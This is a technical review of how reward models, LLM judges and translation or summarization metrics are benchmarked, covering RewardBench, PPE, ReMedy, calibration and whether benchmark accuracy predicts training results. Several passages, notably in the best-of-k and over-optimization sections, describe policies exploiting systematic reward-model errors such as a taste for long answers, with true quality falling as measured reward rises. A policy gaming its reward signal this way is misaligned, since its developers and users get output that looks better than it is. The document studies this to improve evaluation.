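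Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties domain, which leaves 1,763 items. *VERA* (2026) keeps it but asks its judges to pick one answer, so its Ties results, and any average that includes them, are not directly comparable with the published ones. An average can also change little when accuracy in one domain drops sharply. In *VERA*, a small LLM judge's safety accuracy fell from 81% to 50% after it was adapted to new data, while its average over the six domains fell by less than two points.

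## Metrics tried on reward-model benchmarks, and reward models on metric benchmarks

Translation metrics rarely appear on reward-model leaderboards, and reward models built for chatbots rarely enter WMT. Gehrmann argues that each field therefore misses results the other already has. To measure how separate the fields are, he collected up to 300 papers a year on metrics and up to 300 a year on reward models from 2021 to 2025, plus 76 papers in total on LLM judges. He then classified the works they cite by keywords in the titles and abstracts: "metric" for metrics papers, "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward-model papers, and "judge" for papers on LLM judges.

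Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to another. Reward-model papers cited their own field in almost 40% of cases, and metrics papers cited theirs in 15% to 20%. Reward-model papers also cited newer work. For papers from 2025, the average cited work was 3.6 years old, compared with 5.0 years for metrics papers.

Gehrmann warns against reading much into the exact percentages. He chose search words that rarely match irrelevant papers but miss some relevant ones. For example, a cited paper that uses only the word "evaluation" does not count as a metrics paper. The measured share of citations between the two fields may therefore be too low. He also searched for three broad words in one field and a single word in the other, which may explain part of the gap between 40% and 15–20%. Repeating the analysis with 100 or 200 papers a year made no significant difference, but changing the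 sample size would not correct a consistent undercount.

### A translation metric on a reward-model benchmark

Gehrmann's first experiment used *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual version of RewardBench that has most of the original pairs translated into 23 languages and an added test of translation. The pairs in that test come from MAPLE, a dataset that Zhu, Trenous and colleagues (2024) built to train a translation model in *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*. MAPLE has five translations of each source sentence, one by a human and four by the model they wanted to improve. Two professional translators saw all five together and scored each from 1 to 6.

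Gureja and colleagues made easy pairs from the best and worst translations of a sentence. For hard pairs, they took two of the middle three translations, with scores close together but at least half a point apart. Because the human translation usually scored highest, many hard pairs probably contain two outputs of the same model. Such pairs resemble the candidates in best-of-n selection more than most benchmark pairs do.

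The reward models did much worse on the hard pairs, and Gureja and colleagues concluded that such cases need "more sophisticated mechanisms". They had not tried a translation metric, so Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, which has 550 million parameters. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (*CometKiwi*, 2022) trained it on human scores, first from WMT's translation tasks and then from a smaller dataset for estimating quality without references.

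| Accuracy on hard pairs, in % | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.5 | 66 | 52 | 85 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 57 | 61 | 56 | 86 | 65.0 |

Gehrmann compared CometKiwi with GPT-4o and Aya Expanse. CometKiwi beat both on translations into Chinese, came within a point of Aya on translations into German, and lost to both on translations into English. Its average over all four directions would rank seventh if it were added to the 23 models that Gureja and colleagues tested. Its average over the two directions out of English is 77%, higher than any of the 23, though Gemma 2 is close behind at 75.5%.

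Each translation direction has only 100 hard pairs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points. CometKiwi's 6-point lead over GPT-4o into Chinese could easily be chance, and Tülu 2 13B DPO, a much weaker model overall, also scored 86. Of the gaps between CometKiwi and GPT-4o, only GPT-4o's 18-point lead on Chinese to English is clearly too large to be chance.

The split may come from CometKiwi's second stage of training, which included English–German and English–Chinese but neither reverse direction. Nobody has tested this, and Gemma and Tülu show a similar imbalance for Chinese, so the pairs themselves may be easier in one direction. Gehrmann concludes that the mechanisms Gureja and colleagues called for already exist. This fits the results into German and Chinese, where a small specialized metric kept up with far larger models, but not the results into English, where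 CometKiwi's 59% is not far above the 50% of random guessing.

### LLM judges on a summarization benchmark

In his other experiment, Gehrmann tested LLM judges on *SEAHORSE* (2023), a benchmark designed for metrics. It contains 96,645 summaries in six languages, written by eight models and by people. Annotators looked at one summary at a time and answered six yes-or-no questions about it. Gehrmann used the question on attribution, which asks whether the source article supports everything in the summary. He gave the LLMs the annotators' instructions and had them answer yes or no as well.

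| Evaluator | Pearson's r with human labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the article | 0.13 | not reported |
| mT5 trained on general logical inference | 0.43 | not reported |
| mT5 trained on SEAHORSE | 0.59 | not reported |
| LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 to 0.50 | 70.1% to 73.9% |

The best correlation, 0.59, came from mT5, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on SEAHORSE's own labels. Its training data came from the same annotation project and summarization systems as the test data, while the LLM judges worked from a prompt. mT5 was also scored on SEAHORSE's full test set, but Gehrmann had to leave out the how-to guides, which reduced his set from 18,330 items to 7,793. His judges were general LLMs, so the experiment does not show how a reward model trained on preferences would do.

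Disagreement among the annotators limits what any evaluator can score here. Two annotators gave the same answer on attribution 73% of the time, which is about how often the best LLM judges agreed with the labels. If annotators err independently and equally often, each is right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A perfect judge would then score about 84%, so the LLM judges had room to improve. The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, which Gehrmann takes as a sign that they rely on similar features of the text. He says quirks in the annotation may also have caused the low scores, and concludes that it is unclear whether LLM judges have caught up with trained metrics on this task.

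Correlation and accuracy ranked some of the judges differently. One had a correlation of 0.45 and an accuracy of 70.1%, and another had 0.42 and 72.1%. A difference in strictness can produce this pattern. Suppose articles support 60 of 100 summaries. A lenient judge accepts 55 of those 60 and 22 of the 40 unsupported ones, for an accuracy of 73% and a correlation of 0.43. A strict judge accepts 38 of the 60 and only 7 of the 40, for an accuracy of 71% and a correlation of 0.45. The strict judge is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid publishing unsupported claims, despite its lower accuracy.

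The trained metric generalized to mFACE, another summarization dataset, which covers 45 languages, but only for some qualities. Its correlation for attribution was 0.52, the same as for a model trained on mFACE itself. Its correlation for comprehensibility was 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on mFACE.

### Segment level, system level and calibration

Reward-model benchmarks report overall accuracy at picking the best output. Gehrmann also argues, on theoretical grounds, that this is closer to a system-level assessment than to a segment-level one. He suspects this is one reason the benchmarks predict training results poorly, and he recommends reporting segment-level results.

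His own definition of segment-level testing supports the opposite conclusion. Under that definition, a segment-level test checks whether an evaluator correctly ranks individual pairs of outputs, and each chosen–rejected pair does this. In a system-level test, errors on single prompts can offset one another, but on RewardBench every misjudged pair lowers the accuracy. In the earlier example, the evaluator ranked two systems correctly but ordered only one in five pairs of outputs correctly, so it would score 20% on RewardBench. RewardBench 2 mostly uses four answers instead of two, but it still compares answers to the same prompt.

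Gehrmann's point about calibration holds regardless of this comparison. A reward model is calibrated if the gap between two answers' scores correctly predicts how likely the higher-scored answer is to be better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, so a calibrated reward model should be right on about 73% of the pairs with that gap. Doubling all its scores would leave its accuracy the same, but those pairs would now have a gap of 2, which corresponds to 88%. WMT's segment-level accuracy would not detect this miscalibration either, because tie calibration fits its threshold to each evaluator's own scale.

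Calibration matters more for some training methods than for others. Gehrmann gives the example of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on chosen–rejected pairs without a separate reward model. When an outside evaluator labels those pairs, DPO normally uses only its choice of the better answer, not the size of the score gap. Bad calibration can affect PPO more because PPO uses the scores themselves.

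Gehrmann recommends that developers test new methods of modelling human preferences on both kinds of benchmark, and that the two fields share what they know about ties, calibration and data collection. He does not want the fields to merge, because benchmarks would become less informative if everyone optimized for the same few. Reward models also often encode one organization's rules, for instance about which requests to refuse, and a public benchmark cannot rank such models fairly.

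### Evaluators that borrow from both fields

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) followed part of this advice before Gehrmann's paper appeared. It combines existing evaluators instead of training a new one. The simpler version rescales each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted sum. A search procedure tries different weights and keeps those that make the sum agree best with human scores. The other version replaces the weighted sum with decision trees and removes the least useful evaluators one at a time.

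For translation, MetaMetrics fitted its combination of evaluators to WMT's MQM scores from 2020 to 2022, with Kendall's tau as the target, and tested it on later years. A version built for RewardBench ranked fifth of 155 entries in November 2024. Gehrmann notes that MetaMetrics did well on both kinds of benchmark, but with different models. The same method of combining evaluators worked on both after the combination was refitted.

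Tan and Monz (2025) trained a translation metric, ReMedy, the way developers train reward models. Most trained metrics learn to predict human scores, but annotators often disagree about those scores, so Tan and Monz instead used pairs of translations of the same source and trained ReMedy to score the preferred one higher. They added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss equal to the difference between the two human scores, so that ReMedy learns to leave a larger gap between its own scores when one translation is much better.

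| WMT 2022, MQM data | Parameters | System-level pairwise accuracy | Segment-level accuracy with tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, single model | 0.5 billion | 82.8% | 54.5% |
| ReMedy, same base model | 0.5 billion | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| MetricX-XXL | 13 billion | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| ReMedy, largest version | 9 billion | 91.2% | 58.9% |

The comparison with COMET-22 is the most informative, because both metrics start from the same language model. ReMedy was ahead by 3 points on systems and about 1 point on segments. Some of that lead may come from differences in training data rather than from the use of pairs. The largest version of ReMedy matched MetricX on segments and was clearly better on systems. On WMT's 2024 data, ReMedy instead led on segments, with 60.2% against 58.5% for the next best metric, and was practically level with the leader on systems.

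ReMedy also gives evidence that calibration matters. When a 2-billion-parameter version was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, its scores drifted very high. The loss does not constrain the average score, and the model can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between scores. Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3.

| ReMedy, 2 billion parameters | Mean score | Standard deviation | System-level accuracy | Segment-level accuracy |
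|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss only | 17.18 | 5.37 | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| With the penalty | 1.33 | 0.50 | 90.9% | 54.9% |

The penalty added 11.3 points at the system level but only 2.7 at the segment level, probably because a system's average gives more weight to sources with wide gaps. A source with gaps ten times as wide as another's counts ten times as much when systems are compared, while segment-level accuracy counts each pair once, whatever its gap. Tan and Monz did not test this explanation. If it is right, a system-level test can reveal badly scaled scores that a segment-level test mostly misses. Gehrmann's recommendation is based on the opposite assumption.

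### Accuracy and Kendall's tau for grammar correction

Research on grammar correction has used both traditions' measures side by side. In *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on SEEDA, a dataset of human judgments on corrected sentences. They report accuracy and Kendall's tau for their models and for older metrics, several of which compare a system's edits with those in a reference correction. The last column gives 2 × accuracy − 1, which tau would equal if there were no ties.

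| Evaluator | Accuracy | Reported tau | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model built on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| M², compares edits with a reference | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| GoToScorer | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The Qwen-based model leads GPT-5 by 0.01 in accuracy and trails it by 0.01 in tau, so the two are level. That is impressive for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it had an advantage over GPT-5, which was only prompted. Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen-based model on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, five times over. They do not say whether pairs about the same sentence could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

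M² and GoToScorer have the same accuracy but very different taus. Ties could explain this if they count as errors for accuracy and as neutral for tau. M² would get its accuracy and tau if it ordered 50% of pairs correctly, reversed 33% and tied 17%, since 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17. GoToScorer would have to reverse 49%. Accuracy alone would then not distinguish frequent ties from frequent reversals.

The Qwen-based model shows the opposite mismatch, with a reported tau of 0.62 that is too low for its 84% accuracy. If it orders 84% of pairs correctly, it reverses at most 16%, so tau on those pairs must be at least 0.68. The reported tau must therefore include pairs that the accuracy leaves out, such as those that humans tied, or average the results differently. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even when one paper reports both measures on one dataset, readers cannot safely convert one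 into the other without knowing which pairs went into each.

### Trials as a training or decoding signal

None of these studies shows that training with an evaluator that has a better benchmark score produces a better model. Gureja and colleagues say they don't know whether a high score on their benchmark leads to better results after training, and Gehrmann didn't train any models.

Tan and Monz tested ReMedy as a training signal. They had it score three translations of each source, one by a human, one by GPT-4 and one by the translation model ALMA-13B. They then trained ALMA-13B to favour the better-scored translations over the worse ones. Using ReMedy instead of XCOMET in this procedure raised BLEU by 1.2 points on WMT's 2022 test set and 1.4 on the 2023 set, and raised four neural metrics by 0.1 to 0.5 points. One of the four was XCOMET, so ReMedy's own scores are not the only evidence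 of a gain. But no human judged the translations, and two evaluators are too few to show whether agreement with human scores predicts success in training.

Wu and colleagues used their reward model to steer a grammar corrector as it generated text, without changing the corrector's parameters. At each step, the system weighs the corrector's probability for each continuation against the reward model's score. This is closer to best-of-n selection than to training. Of the three versions they tried, one raised the average reward from 3.02 to 3.53, and the other two lowered it slightly. GPT-5, as an outside judge, preferred the successful version to the unsteered corrector in 64% of comparisons.

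## Preference Proxy Evaluations: accuracy and correlation tested against trained models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tested whether pairwise accuracy or ranking correlation better predicts training results. This comparison requires both measures for each reward model and a policy trained with that model. Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), trained one policy with each of nine reward models, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the policies' answers.

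### Human votes and automatically checked answers

The first part of PPE consists of 16,038 pairs of answers, each with one Chatbot Arena user's vote. The answers come from 20 language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Frick and colleagues preferred models already trained with some form of RLHF, because they expected those models' answers to be harder for reward models to tell apart.

The second part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. One of four language models answered each prompt 32 times, as in best-of-n selection, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. The errors are ones the model made on its own. The researchers dropped prompts on which the model was always right or always wrong. With a few exceptions, they also dropped those on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers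 were right, partly because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess.

Answer length explains some of the votes. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favors longer answers, agreed with 59.8% of the votes. Three of the nine reward models in the training experiment did worse. The baseline agreed with only 6% of the votes for the shorter answer. On pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it chose the right one 46% of the time.

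### Measures based on the votes

Frick and colleagues computed seven measures from the votes. The first is pairwise accuracy, which leaves out votes for a tie.

Three measures compare the reward model with human votes at the system level. The reward model's preferences between answers give each of the 20 language models a win rate against each of the others, and these win rates produce a ranking. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau compare that ranking with the one from human votes. For each language model, row-wise Pearson correlation compares its win rates against the other models according to the reward model with those according to human votes.

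The last three metrics deal with confidence. Separability is the share of language model pairs that the reward model can distinguish with statistical confidence. A pair counts even if the order is wrong, so the length baseline scores 76%, about the same as several real reward models. Confidence agreement rises with confident rankings that match the human ones and falls with confident rankings in the opposite order. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

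### Best-of-k curves and the area under the ROC curve

The checked answers allow a direct test of how well a reward model selects correct ones. For each k from 1 to 32, the test draws k of the answers at random, takes the one the reward model scores highest, and records how often that answer is right. Plotting the results against k gives a best-of-k curve.

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to a prompt 9, 7, 5 and 3. Only the answer that scored 7 is correct.

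| k | Perfect evaluator picks a right answer | This reward model picks a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

With two answers to choose from, the reward model does better than picking at random. As k grows, the sample is more likely to include the wrong answer that the model overrates, and the curve falls, which is a small-scale example of over-optimization.

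Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers. The maximum is the highest point, 33% here, and the end score is the last point, here 0%. The third is an error measure. With g equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it averages

(g of the chosen answer − highest g in the sample)²

over all samples and all values of k. The square is 1 only if the sample contained a right answer and the reward model missed it, so the measure is the average rate of missed opportunities. In the example, the gaps between the two columns are 0, 17, 50 and 100 points, for an average of 42%.

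Real curves also fall. On answers by Claude 3 Haiku, the scores for the reward model InternLM2-7B peaked at an average of 56.5% over the five tests and ended at an average of 46.2%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Before computing the AUC, the researchers rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in level and range between prompts. A single extreme score can still leave the prompt's other 31 scores close together.

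Preference Proxy Evaluations also measures pairwise accuracy on these data, using five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. The pairs make it possible to test LLM judges too, since comparing 32 answers at once is impractical for a judge.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Every policy started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, and had the starting model answer each one 16 times. Each reward model scored all 16 answers. The answer it scored highest became the "chosen" answer, and the "rejected" answer came from a randomly drawn position in its ranking, with the same drawn positions used for every reward model. They then trained the starting model with DPO on each reward model's 8,000 pairs.

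For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies and three untrained Llama models with one another. About 6,100 users cast 12,190 votes. A Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models, turned the votes into Arena Scores. The scores' 95% intervals extend about 10 points in either direction.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Spearman, ranking of 20 models | Accuracy on right–wrong pairs | Arena Score of the policy |
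|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

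The starting model scored 1178 before training. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower, but within the margin of error, so training with those reward models brought no detectable gain. The best policy came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model. On Chatbot Arena's scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means users would prefer the best over the worst about 56% of the time.

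Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. The policy trained with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest, and the policy trained with the smaller of the two InternLM2 models scored much higher than the one trained with the larger.

### Accuracy predicted the votes and ranking correlation did not

Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena Scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau had almost no relation to those scores. With all prompts combined, the correlation for accuracy is slightly lower, but the pattern is the same.

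| Measure | Pearson's r with the nine Arena Scores |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on votes | 0.71 |
| AUC on checked answers | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on right–wrong pairs | 0.60 |
| Separability | 0.40 |
| Row-wise Pearson | 0.33 |
| Confidence agreement | 0.12 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.06 |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.05 |

A reward model can do well on correlation and badly on accuracy. Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as the voters did, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine, and the policy trained with it was one of the weakest. InternLM2-7B's ranking matched the voters' much less closely, but the policy trained with it was the third best.

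The researchers suggest that accuracy does better because it checks every pair of answers, while ranking measures first average over many. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a summary of the study, LMArena, the group behind Chatbot Arena, concludes that accuracy may suit evaluators that order single answers, as in training, while Spearman's correlation may suit those that rank language models.

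Another reason may be how the training pairs were made. All 16 answers to a prompt came from one language model, so it didn't help a reward model to favor GPT-4o's answers over a weaker model's, even though GPT-4o's are usually better. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the checked answers also come from one model per prompt, and accuracy on them predicted the votes slightly less well than accuracy on pairs from different models did. Frick and colleagues explain that difference by noting that voters care about more than correctness.

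Of the tests checked, mathematics was the best single predictor. The maximum and end scores of the best-of-k curves were weaker predictors than AUC and accuracy. The researchers think the maximum and end scores may matter more for training methods with a higher risk of over-optimization.

Preference Proxy Evaluations also recomputes the Arena Scores with a statistical correction for answer length and formatting. The measures based on votes predicted the corrected scores slightly less well than the original ones, while those based on checked answers predicted both equally well. The vote-based measures therefore probably predict the original scores partly because both reflect the same taste for certain styles.

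### Scoring a reward model by its weakest category

A reward model's average score can hide a weakness that training then exploits. To test this, Frick and colleagues split the prompts into six overlapping categories: hard, easy, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and pairs with similar answers. They rescaled the scores in each category to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no category counted as worst simply because it was harder for every reward model. They compared several ways of combining the six scores, from taking the lowest to taking the highest.

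Nemotron, for example, had 61.9% accuracy on instruction-following prompts, about average for the nine reward models, but 57.9% on coding prompts, the second-lowest. Scoring by the weakest category uses the coding result, which better matches the poor performance of the policy trained with Nemotron.

Giving more weight to a reward model's weak categories raised the correlation with the Arena Scores for nearly every measure. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80, only 0.03 above the headline figure of 0.77, and the researchers found that peak by trying different weightings on the same nine policies. The increase across nearly all measures is better evidence than the peak, but the measures are not independent because they all use the same votes and policies.

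### The negative result for RewardBench

Among these nine reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena Scores of the resulting policies.

The choice of reward models puts RewardBench at a disadvantage to PPE in this comparison. Frick and colleagues chose popular, recent models that did well on RewardBench, without using PPE scores, and this narrows the range of RewardBench scores. Small differences between top scores can come from tuning to the benchmark or from chance, which can also explain the negative correlations among the top translation systems at WMT 2019. The finding still matters to a developer choosing among the top models on RewardBench, but it does not show that the benchmark is misleading over its whole range.

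### What nine reward models can establish

A correlation from nine points is very uncertain. The usual way to get a confidence interval is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z is 0.22 to 1.82, and converting back gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95. The formula also assumes that the nine are a random sample of reward models, which they are not.

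The uncertainty in the Arena Scores accounts for less than a tenth of their variance over the nine policies, so more votes would not have helped much. The main limit is the number of reward models, and Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost.

The evidence that ranking correlation fails is no stronger than the evidence that accuracy works. The interval for Spearman's −0.05 runs from −0.69 to 0.64. Williams's test, which compares two correlations with the same outcome, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the gap between 0.71 and −0.05, which is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level.

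The number of comparisons weakens the evidence further. The researchers correlated the outcome with seven measures in seven categories of the voting data and five measures on the five checked tests, for a total of 74 combinations. If all 74 were useless and independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 would be about 40%. The true chance is lower because the measures overlap heavily. Accuracy was also the standard measure for reward models before the study, so its high correlation is less suspect than that of an obscure combination would have been.

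A more specific weakness is that much of the correlation depends on two related reward models. Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B had the highest accuracy and trained the two best policies. Without them, the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.28 for accuracy on votes and from 0.60 to 0.29 for accuracy on right–wrong pairs. With seven models left, neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Four of the study's nine authors had also worked on Athene. This is not evidence of bias, since the voters did not know which policy they were judging, but it means two of the nine points are not independent.

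### One base model, one training method and one group of voters

Every policy in the experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the results cannot show whether the best reward model for that model is also best for others. Malik and colleagues later found that a reward model's usefulness depends on whether it comes from the same model lineage as the policy.

DPO is also an easy test of pairwise accuracy, because DPO ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Its answers are fixed before training, whereas under PPO the policy can learn to produce new outputs that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may call for different qualities in a reward model.

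The test also closely matched the outcome, because Chatbot Arena supplied the votes in the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final judgments. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore stronger evidence for a developer who wants to please similar users than for one who wants, say, a more accurate medical assistant.

### Later results

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a newer series of reward models, describes PPE as reliable because it correlates strongly with training results. The paper relies on the original experiment for this and does not retest the correlation.

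*R-Align* (2026) offers a partial test with a different starting model, Qwen3-8B, and online training, in which the policy keeps producing new answers for scoring. Its judges are LLMs that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on PPE's human votes (65.2% and 65.1%), but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward kept rising. Across all the judges tested, accuracy on PPE's human votes had a correlation of only 0.22 with the policies' average results on eight tests.

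This figure is statistically compatible with the 0.77, because the experiment appears to have included seven judges, which gives an interval of −0.64 to 0.83. The judges' accuracies also lay between 62.2% and 65.7%, a much narrower range than the ten points in the 2024 study. Without RRM-32B, the paper's published averages give a correlation of 0.65 for the other six judges, so one failed policy accounts for most of the disagreement. That failure still shows that a reward model with a respectable PPE score can ruin a policy. *R-Align* also measured outcomes with automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, instead of votes by Chatbot Arena users.

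Further evidence supports the negative result for the first RewardBench, at least in mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 reward models with two policies, using both best-of-n selection and PPO. Existing benchmarks predicted the results poorly. The paper also measured how far each reward model led best-of-n selection away from the true reward as n grew. Scores on math pairs like RewardBench's, which set a human solution against a faulty one by GPT-4, explained 1% to 3% of the variation in that measure. Scores from comparing one right solution with nine wrong ones from various models explained 80% to 94%.

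PPE's checked answers meet part of that recommendation. Each prompt has many right and wrong answers, and an evaluator cannot tell them apart by author because a single model wrote all 32. Using a single model also means they do not meet the other part. Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test PPE itself.

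## Reward models of equal accuracy that train different policies

The nine reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment came from several developers and differed in size, training data and base model. When two of them had similar accuracy but trained policies of different quality, any of those differences could have been the cause. Other researchers have run more controlled experiments. Most of these replace human judgment with a "true" reward, usually the score of another reward model, so that researchers can calculate exactly how much each policy gained or lost.

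### A synthetic test with a known true reward

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (not the later paper with a similar title by Kim, Kang and colleagues) trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs. All ten started from Llama-3-instruct-8B, but the paper swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a different share of the pairs for each one. Each model then served as the true reward, with each of the other nine as an imperfect stand-in for it, which gives 90 combinations.

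The starting policy was also Llama-3-instruct-8B. The researchers improved it with each reward model in two ways: best-of-n selection from 1,280 answers per prompt, and PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting point. They wanted to know the policy regret, which is how much true reward a developer loses by using a stand-in. In theory, regret compares the policy with the best one possible at the same distance from the starting point, but that policy is out of reach. The researchers instead optimized a second policy directly for the true reward, with the same settings, and calculated

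share of the gain kept = (true reward using the stand-in − starting true reward) / (true reward using the true reward directly − starting true reward).

If the true reward starts at 1.0 and rises to 3.0 when optimized directly, but only to 2.5 when the policy is optimized against the stand-in, the share is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. The share is negative if optimizing against the stand-in lowers the true reward.

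Accuracy on the first RewardBench's prompts and answers correlated with the share of the gain that a stand-in kept (Pearson 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.64 for PPO), but stand-ins of similar accuracy could still keep quite different shares. The PPO result was also unstable, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in an appendix, though both used the same reward models and no penalty.

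The design probably favours accuracy, because swapped labels damage a reward model's judgment of nearly every kind of answer, so almost any test set will reveal the damage. This may be why taking the test answers from the policy itself, instead of from a mix of models, did not reliably help. The change lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n selection and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

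The quality of the two answers in each pair mattered more. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer predicted best-of-n results best, while accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling answer predicted PPO results best. The researchers think this is because PPO pushes the policy further, so errors among the best answers matter more. The subject of the prompts also mattered, at least for best-of-n selection. On math prompts, the results had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on math pairs, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on pairs from other categories.

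### What accuracy implies about over-optimization

The researchers also derived how much over-optimization to expect at a given accuracy. They assume that the reward model's score is the true reward plus random noise:

r = r* + z,

where r* and z are independent, follow normal curves centred on zero, and have variances σ_r² and σ². If a policy reaches an average score of c on the reward model, its expected true reward is d × c, with

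d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

The same two variances determine accuracy, because the reward model orders a pair wrongly when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in true reward. The researchers calculated the link numerically, but it also has an exact form:

d = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

| Accuracy | True gain for every 10 points of measured gain |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 6.5 |
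| 90% | 9.0 |

These assumptions describe only the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Under them, the noise has no pattern, so a policy cannot learn to exploit it, and the true reward rises more slowly than the measured reward but never falls. If the assumptions held, a developer would need to know only a reward model's accuracy.

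Real reward models also make systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, and a policy can learn to produce more of whatever they overrate. Several results in the best-of-n experiments did not fit the curve. When the reward model trained on unswapped labels was treated as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as n grew. But when one trained with 15% of labels swapped was treated as the truth, it fell noticeably for nearly every stand-in, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

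### Accuracy compared with correlation and best-of-five

The researchers then tried other measures, computing each one separately on the five answers to each prompt and averaging the results across prompts. The table gives each measure's Spearman correlation with the share of the gain kept.

| Measure | Best-of-n selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
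| Accuracy, five answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Pearson's r | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| True reward of the top-scored answer of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The correlation measures beat accuracy by about 0.01, which is too little to matter. Without ties, tau is accuracy on a different scale, so the gaps of 0.009 and 0.015 between the two can come only from sampling or rare ties. The other small gaps in the table are no more meaningful. Even the direct test of best-of-five selection predicted best-of-n results no better than accuracy did.

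Using five answers instead of two helped slightly more than changing the formula. With a fixed annotation budget, the extra answers still helped best-of-n selection but did not noticeably help PPO.

Calibration error was a poor predictor of policy performance, although Gehrmann had argued that calibration matters for training. All ten reward models were trained with the same recipe, so their calibration may have varied too little for a fair test.

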